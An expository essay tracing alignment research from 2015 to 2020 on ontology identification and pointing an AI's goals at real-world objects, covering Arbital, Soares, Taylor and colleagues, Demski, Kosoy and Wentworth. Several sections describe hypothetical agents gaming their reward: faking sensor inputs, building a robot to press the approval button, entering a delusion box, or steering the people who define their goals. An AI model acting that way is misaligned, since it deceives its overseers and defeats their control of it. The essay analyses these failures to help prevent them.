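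According to Arbital, some people make a similar mistake when they learn that the world is only atoms and despair of finding room for love or free will. Human desires evolved along with the brain's ways of representing people and colours, and respond to those representations, so a mental picture of a cloud of atoms doesn't trigger those desires. Someone who concludes that nothing made of atoms can matter has a preference for fundamental people, much as AIXI-atomic has one for fundamental carbon.

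Programmers today know about quarks, so they wouldn't make this particular mistake. But quantum fields have been part of physics for less than a century. Arbital recommends a design that doesn't depend on the current theory being final or, failing that, a prominent note that the design does depend on this.

### Utility rebinding

An agent with common sense that discovered nuclei would instead conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus and that bonds were shared electrons, and it would keep making diamonds. Utility rebinding means redefining a utility function's terms in this way so that the function still applies when the world model changes.

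According to Arbital, nobody had even a candidate formula for it. This is slightly unfair to de Blanc, who had published one in 2011, although he had tried it only on a short corridor. *What's a good ontology?*, a blog post also from 2015, called his paper a preliminary attempt and asked which changes of ontology are improvements, a question that comes before rebinding. Adding variables to a model may or may not change its answer, and the post asked which additions are harmless.

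The agent could run into trouble even without discovering new physics. A realistic agent can't model every atom, so it would use a model with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. Suppose it finds that it can save memory by replacing the long list of atoms in a diamond with one entry that gives the stone's weight and location. Its beliefs about the world haven't changed, but its utility function now counts no diamond because the list of type-6 objects is gone. According to Arbital, the agent would probably discover efficient representations like this much earlier than it discovered what things are made of. At the time, there was no theory of how to assign probabilities across such levels, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

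Rebinding also raises questions that did not arise under the old goal. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier because it has two more neutrons. Programmers who thought of atoms as indivisible had no reason to say whether it counts as carbon, because their theory had no neutrons. An agent that redefines carbon as "six protons" would include carbon-14, while one that redefines it as "six protons and six neutrons" would exclude it. Both definitions fit nearly every piece of carbon the programmers had seen. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, but he wrote it long after physicists had discovered neutrons.

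The choice sounds arbitrary for diamonds, and hardly anyone would mind which way it went. Arbital compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. It is easy to say that an adult human is a person and a rock is not. A chimpanzee becomes harder to classify once people learn that minds have parts and that it has some of them. It can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language, in which phrases nest inside other phrases.

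Someone now has to restate "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities. Chimpanzees are people if the new definition requires only planning and empathy, but not if it also requires recursive language, which may exclude newborn babies too. The example assumes that all the facts about chimpanzees are already known, so no further fact about them can show which definition is right. An agent that picks one for technical reasons, perhaps because it is shorter, has made a moral decision that no one asked it to make.

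The diamond example was meant to separate the problem of reference from the complexity of value, but that complexity returns here. Arbital suggests dividing the work. One part is formal, such as redefining carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind, or ensuring that a new definition at least includes carbon-12. Another part is detecting borderline cases and referring them to people. The formal part is almost all of the work for diamonds. Defining "person" would leave much more to human judgment, because the borderline cases include animals, infants and patients with severe brain damage.

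### Finding the programmers

An agent that refers borderline cases to people must be able to identify those people. Its goal might include an instruction to consult its programmers whenever it is unsure, but a change of model can disrupt the term "programmer" as well as "carbon". If the agent's definition says that programmers are made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify its programmers to ask them how to rebind its terms.

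The programmers could instead identify themselves by the agent's inputs, as whoever types at a certain keyboard or appears on a certain webcam. That definition would still work after any change in the agent's model of physics, but it would fail if the webcam were replaced. The agent's questions would also then be about its inputs, which can be forged. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had the same gap. Arbital advises designers to record the dependency whichever method they choose, which is sensible but doesn't solve the problem.

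### Soares's version

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Soares's paper on 22 January. It reaches ontology identification by another route. Soares wanted a formal measure of how well an agent achieves goals in the real world, and started from one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed in 2007. They score an agent *π* by

Σ_*M* 2^(−⟨*M*⟩) *R*_*M*(*π*),

where *M* is a program that simulates an environment, ⟨*M*⟩ is its length in bits, and *R*_*M*(*π*) is the total reward that the agent receives there. Simple environments count for more, and AIXI is the ideal solution.

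Soares objected that a high score shows only that an agent is good at getting rewards, and that the agent will fake its inputs to get them whenever that is easier than achieving the real goal. He used an example from real hardware to show how hard it is to foresee every easy route. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. It found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

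One could try replacing the reward *R*_*M*(*π*) with *D*_*M*(*π*), the amount of diamond the agent creates in environment *M*. Soares used almost the same measure as Yudkowsky, counting carbon atoms bonded to four others and adding up the count over time. But *M* is an arbitrary program, so defining *D* requires a way to find the atoms in it. Soares thought any detailed model of a world with diamonds must contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms. The correspondence might still be convoluted and full of borderline cases, because people define their goals in "flawed and leaky abstractions". He called the problem open and cited de Blanc's paper as a preliminary examination of it.

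In Arbital's version, the agent has to find diamonds in its own hypotheses, while in Soares's, an examiner has to find them in the environment before anyone can grade the agent. Soares's version makes the problem harder to dismiss as a quirk of one design, because even an examiner who had the complete program of the universe and could watch everything the agent did would be unable to calculate its score.

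MIRI divided its research in a similar way. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's technical agenda, covers realistic world-models in a chapter on reliable agent designs and value specification in a separate one.

### An artifact of the example?

The most serious objection came from a commenter on Arbital's article, who pointed out that AIXI-atomic fails because its programmers wrote a model of the world by hand and marked the diamonds in it. Nobody was proposing to do this with human values. The serious proposals specified a goal indirectly, by defining what the agent should do in terms of what it perceives, and the commenter didn't think they would have the same problem.

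A system that learns a language has to work out how words correspond to a world it doesn't yet know. If it can learn what "programmer" means this way, it can use the same method again after its beliefs about physics change. The commenter thought it probably wouldn't need to start again, because its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics, and would even help it revise them. For example, an agent that knows it has been talking to programmers all year has good evidence that quantum fields can make up a programmer.

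In a second comment six months later, the commenter wrote that this still seemed a serious concern, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had apparently reached the same view independently. The commenter called the problem an artifact of diamond maximization, which is so easy to state that people are tempted to describe the world by hand and point to the diamond. According to the commenter, people at MIRI had given a subtler justification when pressed, but nobody had published it. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a real problem, but found this a very strange way to describe it.

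The objection is strong against AIXI-atomic. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before they knew about hydrogen, and kept using it for the same stuff afterwards. A learner that picks up "diamond" from jewellers and geologists wouldn't conclude that diamonds don't exist just because carbon atoms have parts. Arbital's article presents the failure as another reason not to write utility functions by hand, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point.

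The commenter's suggestion helps less with the unknown representation. A system may use the word "diamond" correctly in every conversation, but its makers still have to connect the goal to whatever in the system produces that use. If they define the goal in terms of perceptions, they need to explain why a good picture of a diamond isn't enough. The suggestion assumes that the system's concept will be about the stone rather than the picture, which Yudkowsky and Legg had argued about in 2008. Learning from usage is also little help with the chimpanzee, because the people who use the word "person" haven't settled whether it applies to one.

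Arbital also acknowledges that engineers might avoid the problem in practice. If an AI's representations change slowly enough for programmers to read each update, or if each new model comes with a defined relation to the old one, they could correct the goal as the AI changes. Arbital lists this among the problems more likely to be avoided in such ways, at least for an AI that carries out instructions using known algorithms and doesn't rewrite itself. The article also proposes several ways for an agent to find diamonds in a suitable model, such as looking for what causes pictures of diamonds.

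### One problem or several

In his 2016 master's thesis, Pärnpuu, a philosophy student, split ontology identification into several problems, grouped them by how the agent's model changes, and ranked some of them by difficulty.

The easiest changes are changes of detail for which a bridge law links a term in one theory to a term in another. In the physics of heat, for example, the average kinetic energy of gas molecules as they move from place to place is (3/2)*kT*, where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is a constant. An agent that knows this law can move the warm-room goal from air to molecules by substitution, so that "keep the air at 20 degrees" becomes "keep the average kinetic energy at about 6.07 × 10⁻²¹ joules".

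The problem is harder when many arrangements at the lower level produce the same thing at the higher one. Different brain activity in two people can amount to the same pain, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. An agent that identified pain with one pattern of brain activity would miss it in someone whose brain works differently. The problem is harder still when the two theories' terms don't correspond at all. Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict the motions of the planets, but "mass" has a different role in each. Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, doubted that either logic or further observation could connect the two. He thought the agent would have to understand both theories, but left open what that requires.

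Other problems come from a change of context. An agent that runs errands to help the local economy might learn astronomy and conclude that, on a cosmic scale, driving someone to work achieves nothing. Its old model was right about the errand, but it now measures the result against a larger world than its makers meant it to consider. A medical system that defines humans by their biology might treat a patient with artificial limbs and a brain implant badly, because people's idea of a human being had changed while the definition hadn't. Pärnpuu thought that an agent could follow such changes by studying how people talk and behave, though this won't help with physics that nobody has discovered. He also saw a danger in copying behaviour, since people lower their standards in wartime and a powerful system that did the same could do far more damage.

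For changes in an agent's surroundings, Pärnpuu suggested comparing the old model with the new one and keeping whichever gives the agent a better rate of success. But a warm-room machine that followed this rule would choose a model without lamps, because every reading of 20 counts as a success in that model. He added that the measure of success must not depend on the change of model. However, such a measure would already solve much of the problem.

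He treated goals that rest on false beliefs as a special case. People who thought witches caused disease might build a machine to reduce disease by eliminating witches. When it learned about bacteria, no bridge law would translate "witch" into "bacterium". The machine could recover only if its makers had also told it that the purpose was to reduce disease. A reader of Wei Dai's post had drawn a similar distinction between things that turn out not to be fundamental and things that turn out not to exist.

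Pärnpuu's thesis also includes the researcher Stuart Armstrong's ranking, by danger, of what might happen to a utility function in an ontological crisis. Armstrong saw no danger if the world became incomprehensible to the AI. He saw very high danger if the utility function became scrambled but the AI could still act on it, although people might at least notice the change. He rated a utility function with a lot of noise added as the most dangerous, because that would be difficult to detect.

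The problem of an unknown representation doesn't fit well into Pärnpuu's classification. An engineer who can't find "diamond" in a working model has this problem even if the model never changes, and Pärnpuu discusses it separately, as part of the technical background. He first says that systems whose categories an outsider can locate seem preferable to black boxes. In his conclusion, he says that a system's internal architecture matters little if the system is robust enough, and mentions neural networks as a possible example. But it would be hard to tell whether a network was robust in this way without knowing what its goal referred to.

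He was inclined to think that a single theory would eventually cover the problems, since the human brain copes with a wide variety of such changes. He recommended starting with the easy cases.

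## 2015 to 2019: Aiming a goal past the data at its causes

Arbital's article on ontology identification, which uses AIXI-atomic to show how a hand-written goal fails, also sketches several research directions for building a diamond maximizer that might work. All of them require the agent's goal to be about something that causes its sensory data, such as the stone in front of the webcam.

### Models that programmers can search

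A "transparent prior" would limit the agent to hypotheses in a format that programmers understand and that can describe any computable environment. It is meant to avoid the failures of both AIXI-tl and AIXI-atomic. Programmers can't search AIXI-tl's hypotheses for diamond, and AIXI-atomic's hypotheses can't describe the real world.

Arbital uses the dynamic Bayesian network as an example, though it calls the example unrealistic. This kind of network is a set of variables repeated at each time step, with arrows from each variable to the ones it influences and probabilities that describe how strong the influence is. One variable might represent the object on the table, with an arrow to the light that reaches the lens and another from the light to the picture. A program can follow the arrows back from the picture to its causes, but it can't do this with an arbitrary predictor, which has no such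 arrows.

The hope is that the simplest accurate hypothesis in such a language would already contain a category for diamond. The programmers wouldn't have to know in advance that it would be category 803,844, because they would know where the model keeps its list of categories. But a network can also represent a computer. If the simplest network that predicts the webcam represents a computer running a simulation of the world, the arrows will only connect parts of the computer. The diamond will be somewhere in the simulation, as hard to find as it was in AIXI-tl.

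Even with a readable list of categories, someone has to pick the right one. Programmers could do this by hand, but they might have to repeat it after every change of ontology. A structural description would automate the search. To find carbon atoms in diamond, the agent would look for things made of six smaller things X, near six things Y and six things Z, that share Xs with four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. X, Y and Z are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the description doesn't use those names, so the same search could run on each new model. Arbital suggests that an agent might also find its programmers this way, by looking for the agents that caused its code.

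The programmers still have to guess roughly how the model will represent carbon. If it stores each diamond as one entry with a weight and a location, there will be no groups of six particles for the description to match. About 1% of natural carbon atoms also have a seventh neutron. The description would exclude those atoms and any atom bonded to one, which together make up about one atom in twenty in an ordinary diamond.

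### Causes of pictures

Programmers who can't describe diamond could show the agent labelled pictures and tell it to value whatever caused the positive ones. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the lamp, the camera and the jeweller. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) includes a real example from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, which resembles the tank story but happened in his own laboratory. A classifier there had learned to tell types of bugs apart on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. His group had made the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides to tell them apart.

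Arbital also credits Paul Christiano with identifying a much stranger failure. Suppose an agent is advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences. One of them could predictably decide to simulate many copies of the agent and give them the same inputs, so that the agent couldn't tell whether it was a copy. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be the superintelligence's computer, and the superintelligence could make that cause anything it liked.

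Searching by description or by cause may turn up several candidates. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant, rather than pursue a probability-weighted mixture of them. It also recommends that the agent treat the boundaries of "diamond" as a fact about the past. If the agent's future actions could affect what counts as diamond, the agent would have a reason to make the word mean something plentiful.

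A multi-level map would help with the model that replaces a list of atoms with a single entry. The goal could attach to the coarse entry "diamond", which the map would link to atoms wherever the agent had worked them out. As a first step towards a theory of such maps, Arbital proposed trying two levels, perhaps with half adders, which are circuits that add two binary digits. An agent could represent a half adder either by what it adds or by its logic gates. The agent would have to leave much of the lower level blank and learn new maps from evidence instead of relying on a prebuilt one.

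### The strawberry and the button

Labelled examples have a more basic problem, which Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates with an agent whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal, and a second presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The strawberry causes her to see it, which causes her to believe it is there, which causes her to press the button. The programmers want the agent to learn about the strawberry, but the labels come from her button presses.

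| What happens | Strawberry on the pedestal | Observer believes there is one | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone puts a strawberry there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone puts a scarf there, and the observer slips on a banana peel and hits the button | No | No | Yes |
| The agent makes a convincing plastic strawberry | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent builds a small robot that runs over and presses the button | No | No | Yes |

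The last column matches the labels in every row, including the scarf, which could easily turn up in training. No fact about strawberries explains why the scarf got a positive label. An agent trying to predict the labels as well as possible has to account for the banana peel. "Whatever gets the button pressed" also covers real strawberries, since they do make people press it, so being further along the chain doesn't make this concept less accurate.

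How much this matters depends on how strongly the learner prefers simple concepts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 1,000 labels are mistakes. A learner that uses the strawberry concept and allows for a 1% error rate needs about 81 extra bits to account for the labels. The button concept needs none, so the learner prefers it if its description is less than 81 bits longer than the strawberry concept's. With a million labels and the same error rate, that limit rises to almost 81,000 bits, so collecting more data of the same kind favors the wrong concept.

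Experiments don't help either. If the agent makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether it counts, the observer presses the button and the agent gets a positive label. It gets the same label if it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty. Both tests interfere with the process that was supposed to show what people meant. Arbital's alternative is for the agent to describe the possible goals to people and ask which is right.

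A weak agent may know a lot about strawberries but nothing about the observer's psychology. It would learn the intended concept at first, and could learn the better-fitting one only after becoming more capable.

One remedy is to keep the agent's behavior close to its training examples. If the person in those examples always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the agent would buy the same brand from the same shop. Another remedy is to forbid any concept that depends on the observer or the button. The agent might then get the same predictions from properties of the object on the pedestal that are complicated enough to amount to a model of what fools the observer. Arbital still suggested that engineers might overcome this, for example by capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the agent had learned it well enough.

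### Environmental goals

Taylor and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, made "generalizable environmental goals" one of eight research problems for advanced machine learning. An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world, such as a particular person getting lunch. In their example, a system learns from a camera, a scale, and a human who presses a button when there is food in the room. The system is rewarded in training whenever these indicate food, so a paper picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a fooled human score as high as real lunch, and may take less effort. Taylor and colleagues thought one could see the whole problem of reward hacking as a failure to specify suitable environmental goals.

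They considered Dewey's and Hibbard's work a good framework that left most of the specification unfinished. Someone still had to define what a state of the world is, how plausible each utility function is before any evidence, and how utility functions relate to observations. Everitt and Hutter had made progress only on the last.

Their own proposal starts with a state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a human has just put one in the room while the system watched. A function φ reduces each state to a short list of features, and the utility of a state *S* is

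*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖,

so states score better the closer their features are to those of *G*. Everything then depends on φ. If the engineers choose features that predict future observations well, a real sandwich and a paper one should come out differently, even if they look the same now. Moving the camera would reveal the paper.

This fails if the system unplugs its camera and scale and connects itself to a delusion box, the device that Ring and Orseau had imagined. The box can supply exactly the observations that would follow from a real sandwich, whatever the system does next, so features that only predict observations can't distinguish the box from a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues therefore considered the moment just before the system enters the box. The system could still turn back then and find that there was no sandwich, so the features at that moment should be far from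 those of *G*. If the features inside the box are close to those of *G*, they must have jumped. Requiring features to change slowly would prevent the jump.

The idea is clever, but putting down a real sandwich may also change the predictions suddenly, so a strict limit might stop the features from registering that too. Taylor and colleagues said the idea needed both theory and experiments.

Training against tampering was closer to what engineers could already try. In Arbital's version, the agent's abilities grow in stages, and each stage gives it an easier way to fake success. In the early stages, the agent receives an extra signal that marks which successes were fake. The engineers then switch the signal off and see whether the agent ignores new ways to cheat while still using its new abilities to get real apricots. Yudkowsky thought this was worth trying but somewhat ad hoc, because the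 agent might learn only not to interfere with its reward. If someone else tampered with the button, he would have more confidence in an agent that had identified apricots as the cause of its data.

### Stable pointers to value

Abram Demski introduced the problem's vocabulary in the post *Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function* (2017). He asked how to point an AI at what people value so that the pointer keeps working when the AI optimises hard, and distinguished an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one.

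In the easy problem, the agent seizes control of its own reward, which AIXI has a reason to do. Dewey's observation-utility agent avoids this because it judges every plan by its current utility function. A plan scores no higher for replacing that function with one that always returns the maximum.

The hard problem arises when the utility function is about what some person wants, because the agent can change the person. Demski later wrote in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) that the danger in the easy case is that the AI wireheads itself, and in the hard case that it wireheads us. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 dialogue had the hard problem when it offered to rewire the programmer's brain. Judging plans by the present utility function doesn't obviously help, since that function can be "whatever this person wants" and still give the maximum score to a future in which the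 person wants something easier to provide.

Programmers might try to prevent the AI from influencing its values by defining them as the verdict of an idealised society, much as in Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI can reason about the people in this society but can't drug or flatter them, because they exist only in a definition. In Demski's example, however, the AI finds a copy of itself inside that society. People deliberating for a long time might well build an AI to help them, and it might run the same program. The copy would then make the same decision as the real AI in any given situation. The real AI can therefore influence the verdict that defines its own goal by choosing how to act in the copy's situation, and it has a reason to steer the society towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

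### Teaching a machine what a bridge is

*Stable Pointers to Value II*, which Demski posted in 2018, applied the same thinking to environmental goals. Its example is a system that learns bridge-building from training data. If the system learns a classifier for camera images, it can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Engineers can add such videos to the training set as negative examples, but they can't think of every trick in advance, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

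It would be better to let the system build a model of the world just by predicting its observations, and then train a classifier on the model's states. Demski called this model-utility learning. A new trick should then fail because the model's state doesn't include a physical bridge. The method also offers a way to handle an ontological crisis. When the model changes, the system retrains the classifier on the original examples as the new model represents them. De Blanc's agent could only compare the two models, whereas this one can return to the examples people labelled.

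But "bridge-building" could also mean "the situations that people recorded for this system and labelled as bridge-building". This hypothesis will always fit the examples at least as well as the intended one, even if nobody makes a mistake, so careful labelling isn't enough. The engineers also can't rule it out by adding a negative example, because the hypothesis will predict that label too.

One commenter asked whether this was just overfitting, as if a system trained to play the piano in a green room had learned that pianos must be in green rooms. The comparison is only partly fair, because the engineers can film a piano in a blue room, but any labelled example they give the system must have been labelled by someone.

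Demski next suggested that people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify made-up cases, such as a bridge being built in a world with no human judges. It would count as a bridge under the intended concept but not under the concept about labels. To ask such questions, though, the system would have to explain its model in terms people understand, which Demski considered a new source of trouble. Another commenter found it frustrating that model-utility learning came so close to working. Demski shared the intuition that it should work, but he thought fixing it would require changing how people give feedback. He later included both posts in *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019), a collection of what he called brainstorming posts.

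### The pointer in *Embedded Agency*

The term reached more readers through *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) also released as a paper. It surveys how standard theories of rational action fail when the agent is part of the world it acts on, and so can't model all of that world or treat its own reasoning as separate from it. One of the problems it covers is how to pass a goal on to a more capable successor.

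Demski's 2021 post describes this use of "pointer" as meaning a "compressed pointer", a small amount of information that directs a system to human values without stating them. An AI could have the goal of cooperating with people while knowing very little about them, and its utility function might be much simpler than theirs. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity measures this kind of short instruction for finding someone's values. Demski thought the essence of the difficulty was the hard problem of wireheading. A goal that states less outright depends more on the people it points to, and the AI can influence those people. Wentworth, who borrowed the word, wasn't completely sure that he and Demski meant the same thing by it.

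### Good predictions from the wrong variables

A similar problem can arise in statistics even when no agent is cheating. Steinhardt argued in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model can predict observations well and still be wrong about its latent variables. In 2018 the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, republished the post in a series on learning human values, which a machine would have to infer from people's behavior.

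A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Fitting such a model to enough data will normally recover that setting. If no setting gives the true probabilities, the model is mis-specified, and its parameters may have no true values. Suppose that *y* = *x*² and someone fits a straight line. Data with *x* between 0 and 1 give a slope of 1, while data with *x* between 9 and 10 give a slope of 19. Collecting more points in either range makes the estimate more precise, but the curve has no single correct slope.

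In Steinhardt's main example, a model infers shoppers' utility functions from the drinks they buy. People like cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may attribute the preference to something correlated with warm weather, such as wearing sunglasses. It will then predict sales well all summer but wrongly predict that skiers, who wear sunglasses in the cold, want iced tea. Or it may infer that shoppers hardly care which drink they get. In either case, as Steinhardt pointed out, labeling the model's latent variable "utility" doesn't make it the shoppers' utility function. The engineer's label "air temperature" likewise didn't make a variable refer to the air.

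He recommended judging latent variables by whether they give good predictions across many possible situations, including ones that never happened. A model would then have to get right any part of a utility function that would affect a choice in one of them. He acknowledged that it was unclear how to train a model on situations nobody has observed. One commenter argued that the real problem was a lack of data, and another that a capable learner would keep trying other kinds of model until one fitted. That would fix the straight-line example, but it is less reassuring for models of people, because a model could be right about everything they do and still divide the causes differently from the way they would. Steinhardt and Evans extended the argument to other problems in inferring values from behaviour, such as having only short-term data about each person.

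### Rewards that an agent can't perceive

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) gives a condition under which an agent can learn to pursue a reward that it never observes. One of her examples is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to save someone from malaria in Africa. Alice cares about the result, though she may never see it.

Simply assigning rewards to hidden states is too permissive. Suppose an agent has two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0, and nothing it can observe reveals which is which. If it starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely, it will average 0.5 forever, while an agent that knew the answer would average 1. Defining the reward as the agent's own expectation of it, which is 0.5 for both actions, would remove this gap from the calculation without improving the agent's actual results.

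Kosoy therefore defined what she called an instrumental state by the probability of every future observation under every course of action. A reward function has to be continuous over instrumental states. It also has to give a random mixture of two states the corresponding average of their rewards, because no experiment could tell the mixture from a state with the same probabilities.

Her first theorem shows that this is equivalent to a more practical definition. For every such reward function *r* there is an experiment, a course of action that is certain to end, and a bounded score *f* for the record *h* of what happened, such that

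*r*(*s*) = E[*f*(*h*) | the experiment starts in state *s*].

The experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is right on average. The agent doesn't need to perform it often, and performing it may destroy what it measures. Kosoy illustrated this with an agent whose goal is to have paperclips inside a closed box. It can pull levers that shape scrap metal in the box, and it hears noises that hint at the result. It can also open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruin whatever it has made. The agent has to look sometimes to learn, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

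A second theorem limits how much reward an agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. It covers the simpler case where the agent sees the whole state but doesn't know what the state is worth. A robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight is in this position until it learns which metal is heavier. For a very patient agent, the limit depends mainly on how varied the possible reward functions are and how long the experiment takes.

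The definition avoids de Blanc's translation problem. Any model that predicts observations assigns a probability to every result of the experiment, so the reward has a value in that model whether the model contains atoms, quantum fields or neither. In the warm room, the reward could depend on what the thermometer would read if the machine switched off the lamp and waited an hour. That reward is much closer to a goal about the air than one based on the present reading. But someone has to choose the experiment, and Kosoy left open how to turn a goal stated in one ontology into a reward of this kind.

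The condition also excludes some goals that people might want to give an agent. A diamond in a safe that nothing can open or scan can't affect the reward. The reward is also the same for a real sandwich and a perfect delusion box, because both lead to the same future observations. Kosoy considered a wider class of rewards that also depend on the agent's history, so an agent could score itself lower for having entered the box as long as it remembered doing so. This class is so flexible that, for any behaviour, it contains a reward that makes that behaviour optimal.

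The agent's own destruction is another difficult case. A robot bodyguard may have to block a bullet with its body. If all it could observe after that is a single signal meaning "destroyed", its reward would be the same whether or not the person it was guarding survived.

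## 2020: Human values as a function of latent variables

De Blanc and Yudkowsky had asked how an agent could carry its own goal over to a better model of the world. In 2020, John Wentworth asked how an AI could pursue the goals of a person whose world model differs from the AI's and is probably worse.

### Translating for a machine

In *Alignment as Translation*, a post from early 2020, Wentworth imagined software with unlimited computing power and data, and a perfect model of the physical world at the level of molecules or below. It could answer any question posed in those terms. But it would have no built-in notion of a tree or a cat, because treating a tree as one object would only make its predictions less accurate. Someone who wanted more oak trees would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules are oak trees. Wentworth called this kind of translation the central problem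 of alignment.

He doubted most ways of translating what people want into terms software can use. People can translate by hand, as programmers do now, but they work slowly and make mistakes. Examples depend too much on how the software generalises from them. Rewards require someone to check that the translation was right, which is no easier than specifying what people want.

The AI could do the translating itself, but someone would first have to specify that task in terms it can use. Wentworth compared this to teaching English to Korean speakers by pointing at trees and saying "tree", when they don't realise they are meant to be learning a language. If someone first tells them "please learn this language" in Korean, they can probably learn from the examples, but that instruction has to be translated without their help.

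One commenter doubted that an AI would model the world molecule by molecule, since people use concepts at many levels and an AI probably would too. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited data and computing power would often use such concepts. But he pointed out that this makes translation easier only if the AI's concepts resemble human ones, and he expected them to do so only where the structure of the world favours particular concepts.

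Another commenter thought that an AI that acted slowly and reversibly would avoid perhaps 95% of the trouble, because people could stop it when a translation went wrong. Wentworth replied that "reversible" is also a human concept that needs translating, and he expected the remaining errors to be the ones that look fine until it is too late.

### Bets that nobody can settle

In a review of *The Pointers Problem* about a year after publishing it, Wentworth explained how he reached its main idea. In the second half of 2020 he was reading about the theory of the firm, the branch of economics about why companies exist and how they are organised, hoping someone had already solved a version of the alignment problem. Most of it was little use to him, but he took one difficulty from it, that sometimes nobody can tell what happened, even in hindsight. A company can't assign blame for a mistake if it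 can't find out who made it, and two people can't bet on an event if neither will ever learn the outcome.

The same thing can happen with what people value. Suppose someone pays to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the customer may never find out, though they would be quite unhappy if they did.

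The mathematics of expected utility doesn't require an agent ever to learn its utility, although people usually think of utility as something the agent will learn later. The customer can use the probability that the plaque will be aboard to decide whether the engraving is worth the price. Once Wentworth had noticed that people may never learn the inputs to their own utility functions, he could easily move to the idea that some inputs might not correspond to anything observable, even in principle.

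### A person as a textbook agent

*The Pointers Problem*, which Wentworth published on 18 November 2020, represents a person as an ideal decision-maker. The person's world model is a causal network, a set of variables *X* with arrows from causes to their effects. One of the variables, *X*ₐ, is the person's own action, and the person chooses the value *x* that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*X*ₐ = *x*)].

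The "do" means that the person sets the variable instead of observing it. Wentworth had explained this operation in *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* with a small program containing four quantities:

| Quantity | How the program computes it | Normal value | Value after do(linear = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Fixed | 4 | 4 |
| constant | Fixed | 3 | 3 |
| linear | 2x + constant | 11 | 0 |
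| result | x² + linear | 27 | 16 |

Setting "linear" to 0 changes the result, which depends on it, but leaves x and the constant alone.

Wentworth's ideal person has no biases and makes no reasoning errors. The person also stands outside the world they act on, which avoids the problems of embedded agency that Demski and Garrabrant had surveyed. Wentworth acknowledged that this defines the problem only within one model. The advantage is that any remaining difficulty can't be due to human irrationality.

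Most of the variables in the network are latent, and the person's utility depends mainly on those.

A full network of this kind would not fit in anyone's head, because it would need variables for billions of people and the head is itself part of the world it has to represent. Wentworth's solution was lazy evaluation, a programming technique in which a program computes a value only when something needs it. A program can store an infinite list in little memory by storing the rule that produces the items. A causal model can also save space by reusing smaller models, as a program reuses subroutines. For example, an engineer modeling a circuit that adds 32-digit binary numbers can describe the part that adds one column and reuse that description for every column.

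A person can likewise have one general model of a human being and apply it to anyone as needed. Their world model then implicitly includes the happiness of some man in Mumbai whom they have never thought about and never will.

They can also value his happiness without working it out. Suppose the person's utility is a sum with one term for each human being, *u*(*X*) = Σᵢ *f*(*X*ᵢ), and they are choosing between actions *a* and *b*, which affect only the third person. Every other term has the same expected value under both actions, so those terms cancel:

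E[*u* | do(*a*)] − E[*u* | do(*b*)] = E[*f*(*X*₃) | do(*a*)] − E[*f*(*X*₃) | do(*b*)].

The person can therefore maximise a sum of eight billion terms by looking at one of them, without knowing the total. Real actions may have small effects on nearly everyone, but Wentworth argued that noise makes most of these effects impossible to predict, so people can leave them out of the comparison.

The shortcut depends on the form of the utility function. If the person cared only about the happiness of the least happy human, helping the third person would matter only if nobody else was worse off, so they would have to consider other people before deciding. Wentworth thought people clearly do make decisions in roughly the lazy way, since nobody stops to estimate how good the whole world is.

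### Happiness and smiles

A network with two variables is enough to show how the true value of a latent variable can differ from someone's estimate of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stranger is happy with probability 0.5, and that happy people smile in 90% of photographs and unhappy people in 20%. The arrow runs from happiness to smiling, and the viewer's utility is 1 if the stranger is happy and 0 otherwise.

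When the viewer sees a smile, the probability that the stranger is happy rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

Without a smile, the probability that the stranger is happy falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11. If someone paints a smile on the stranger's face, the smile no longer depends on happiness, and the probability stays at 0.5.

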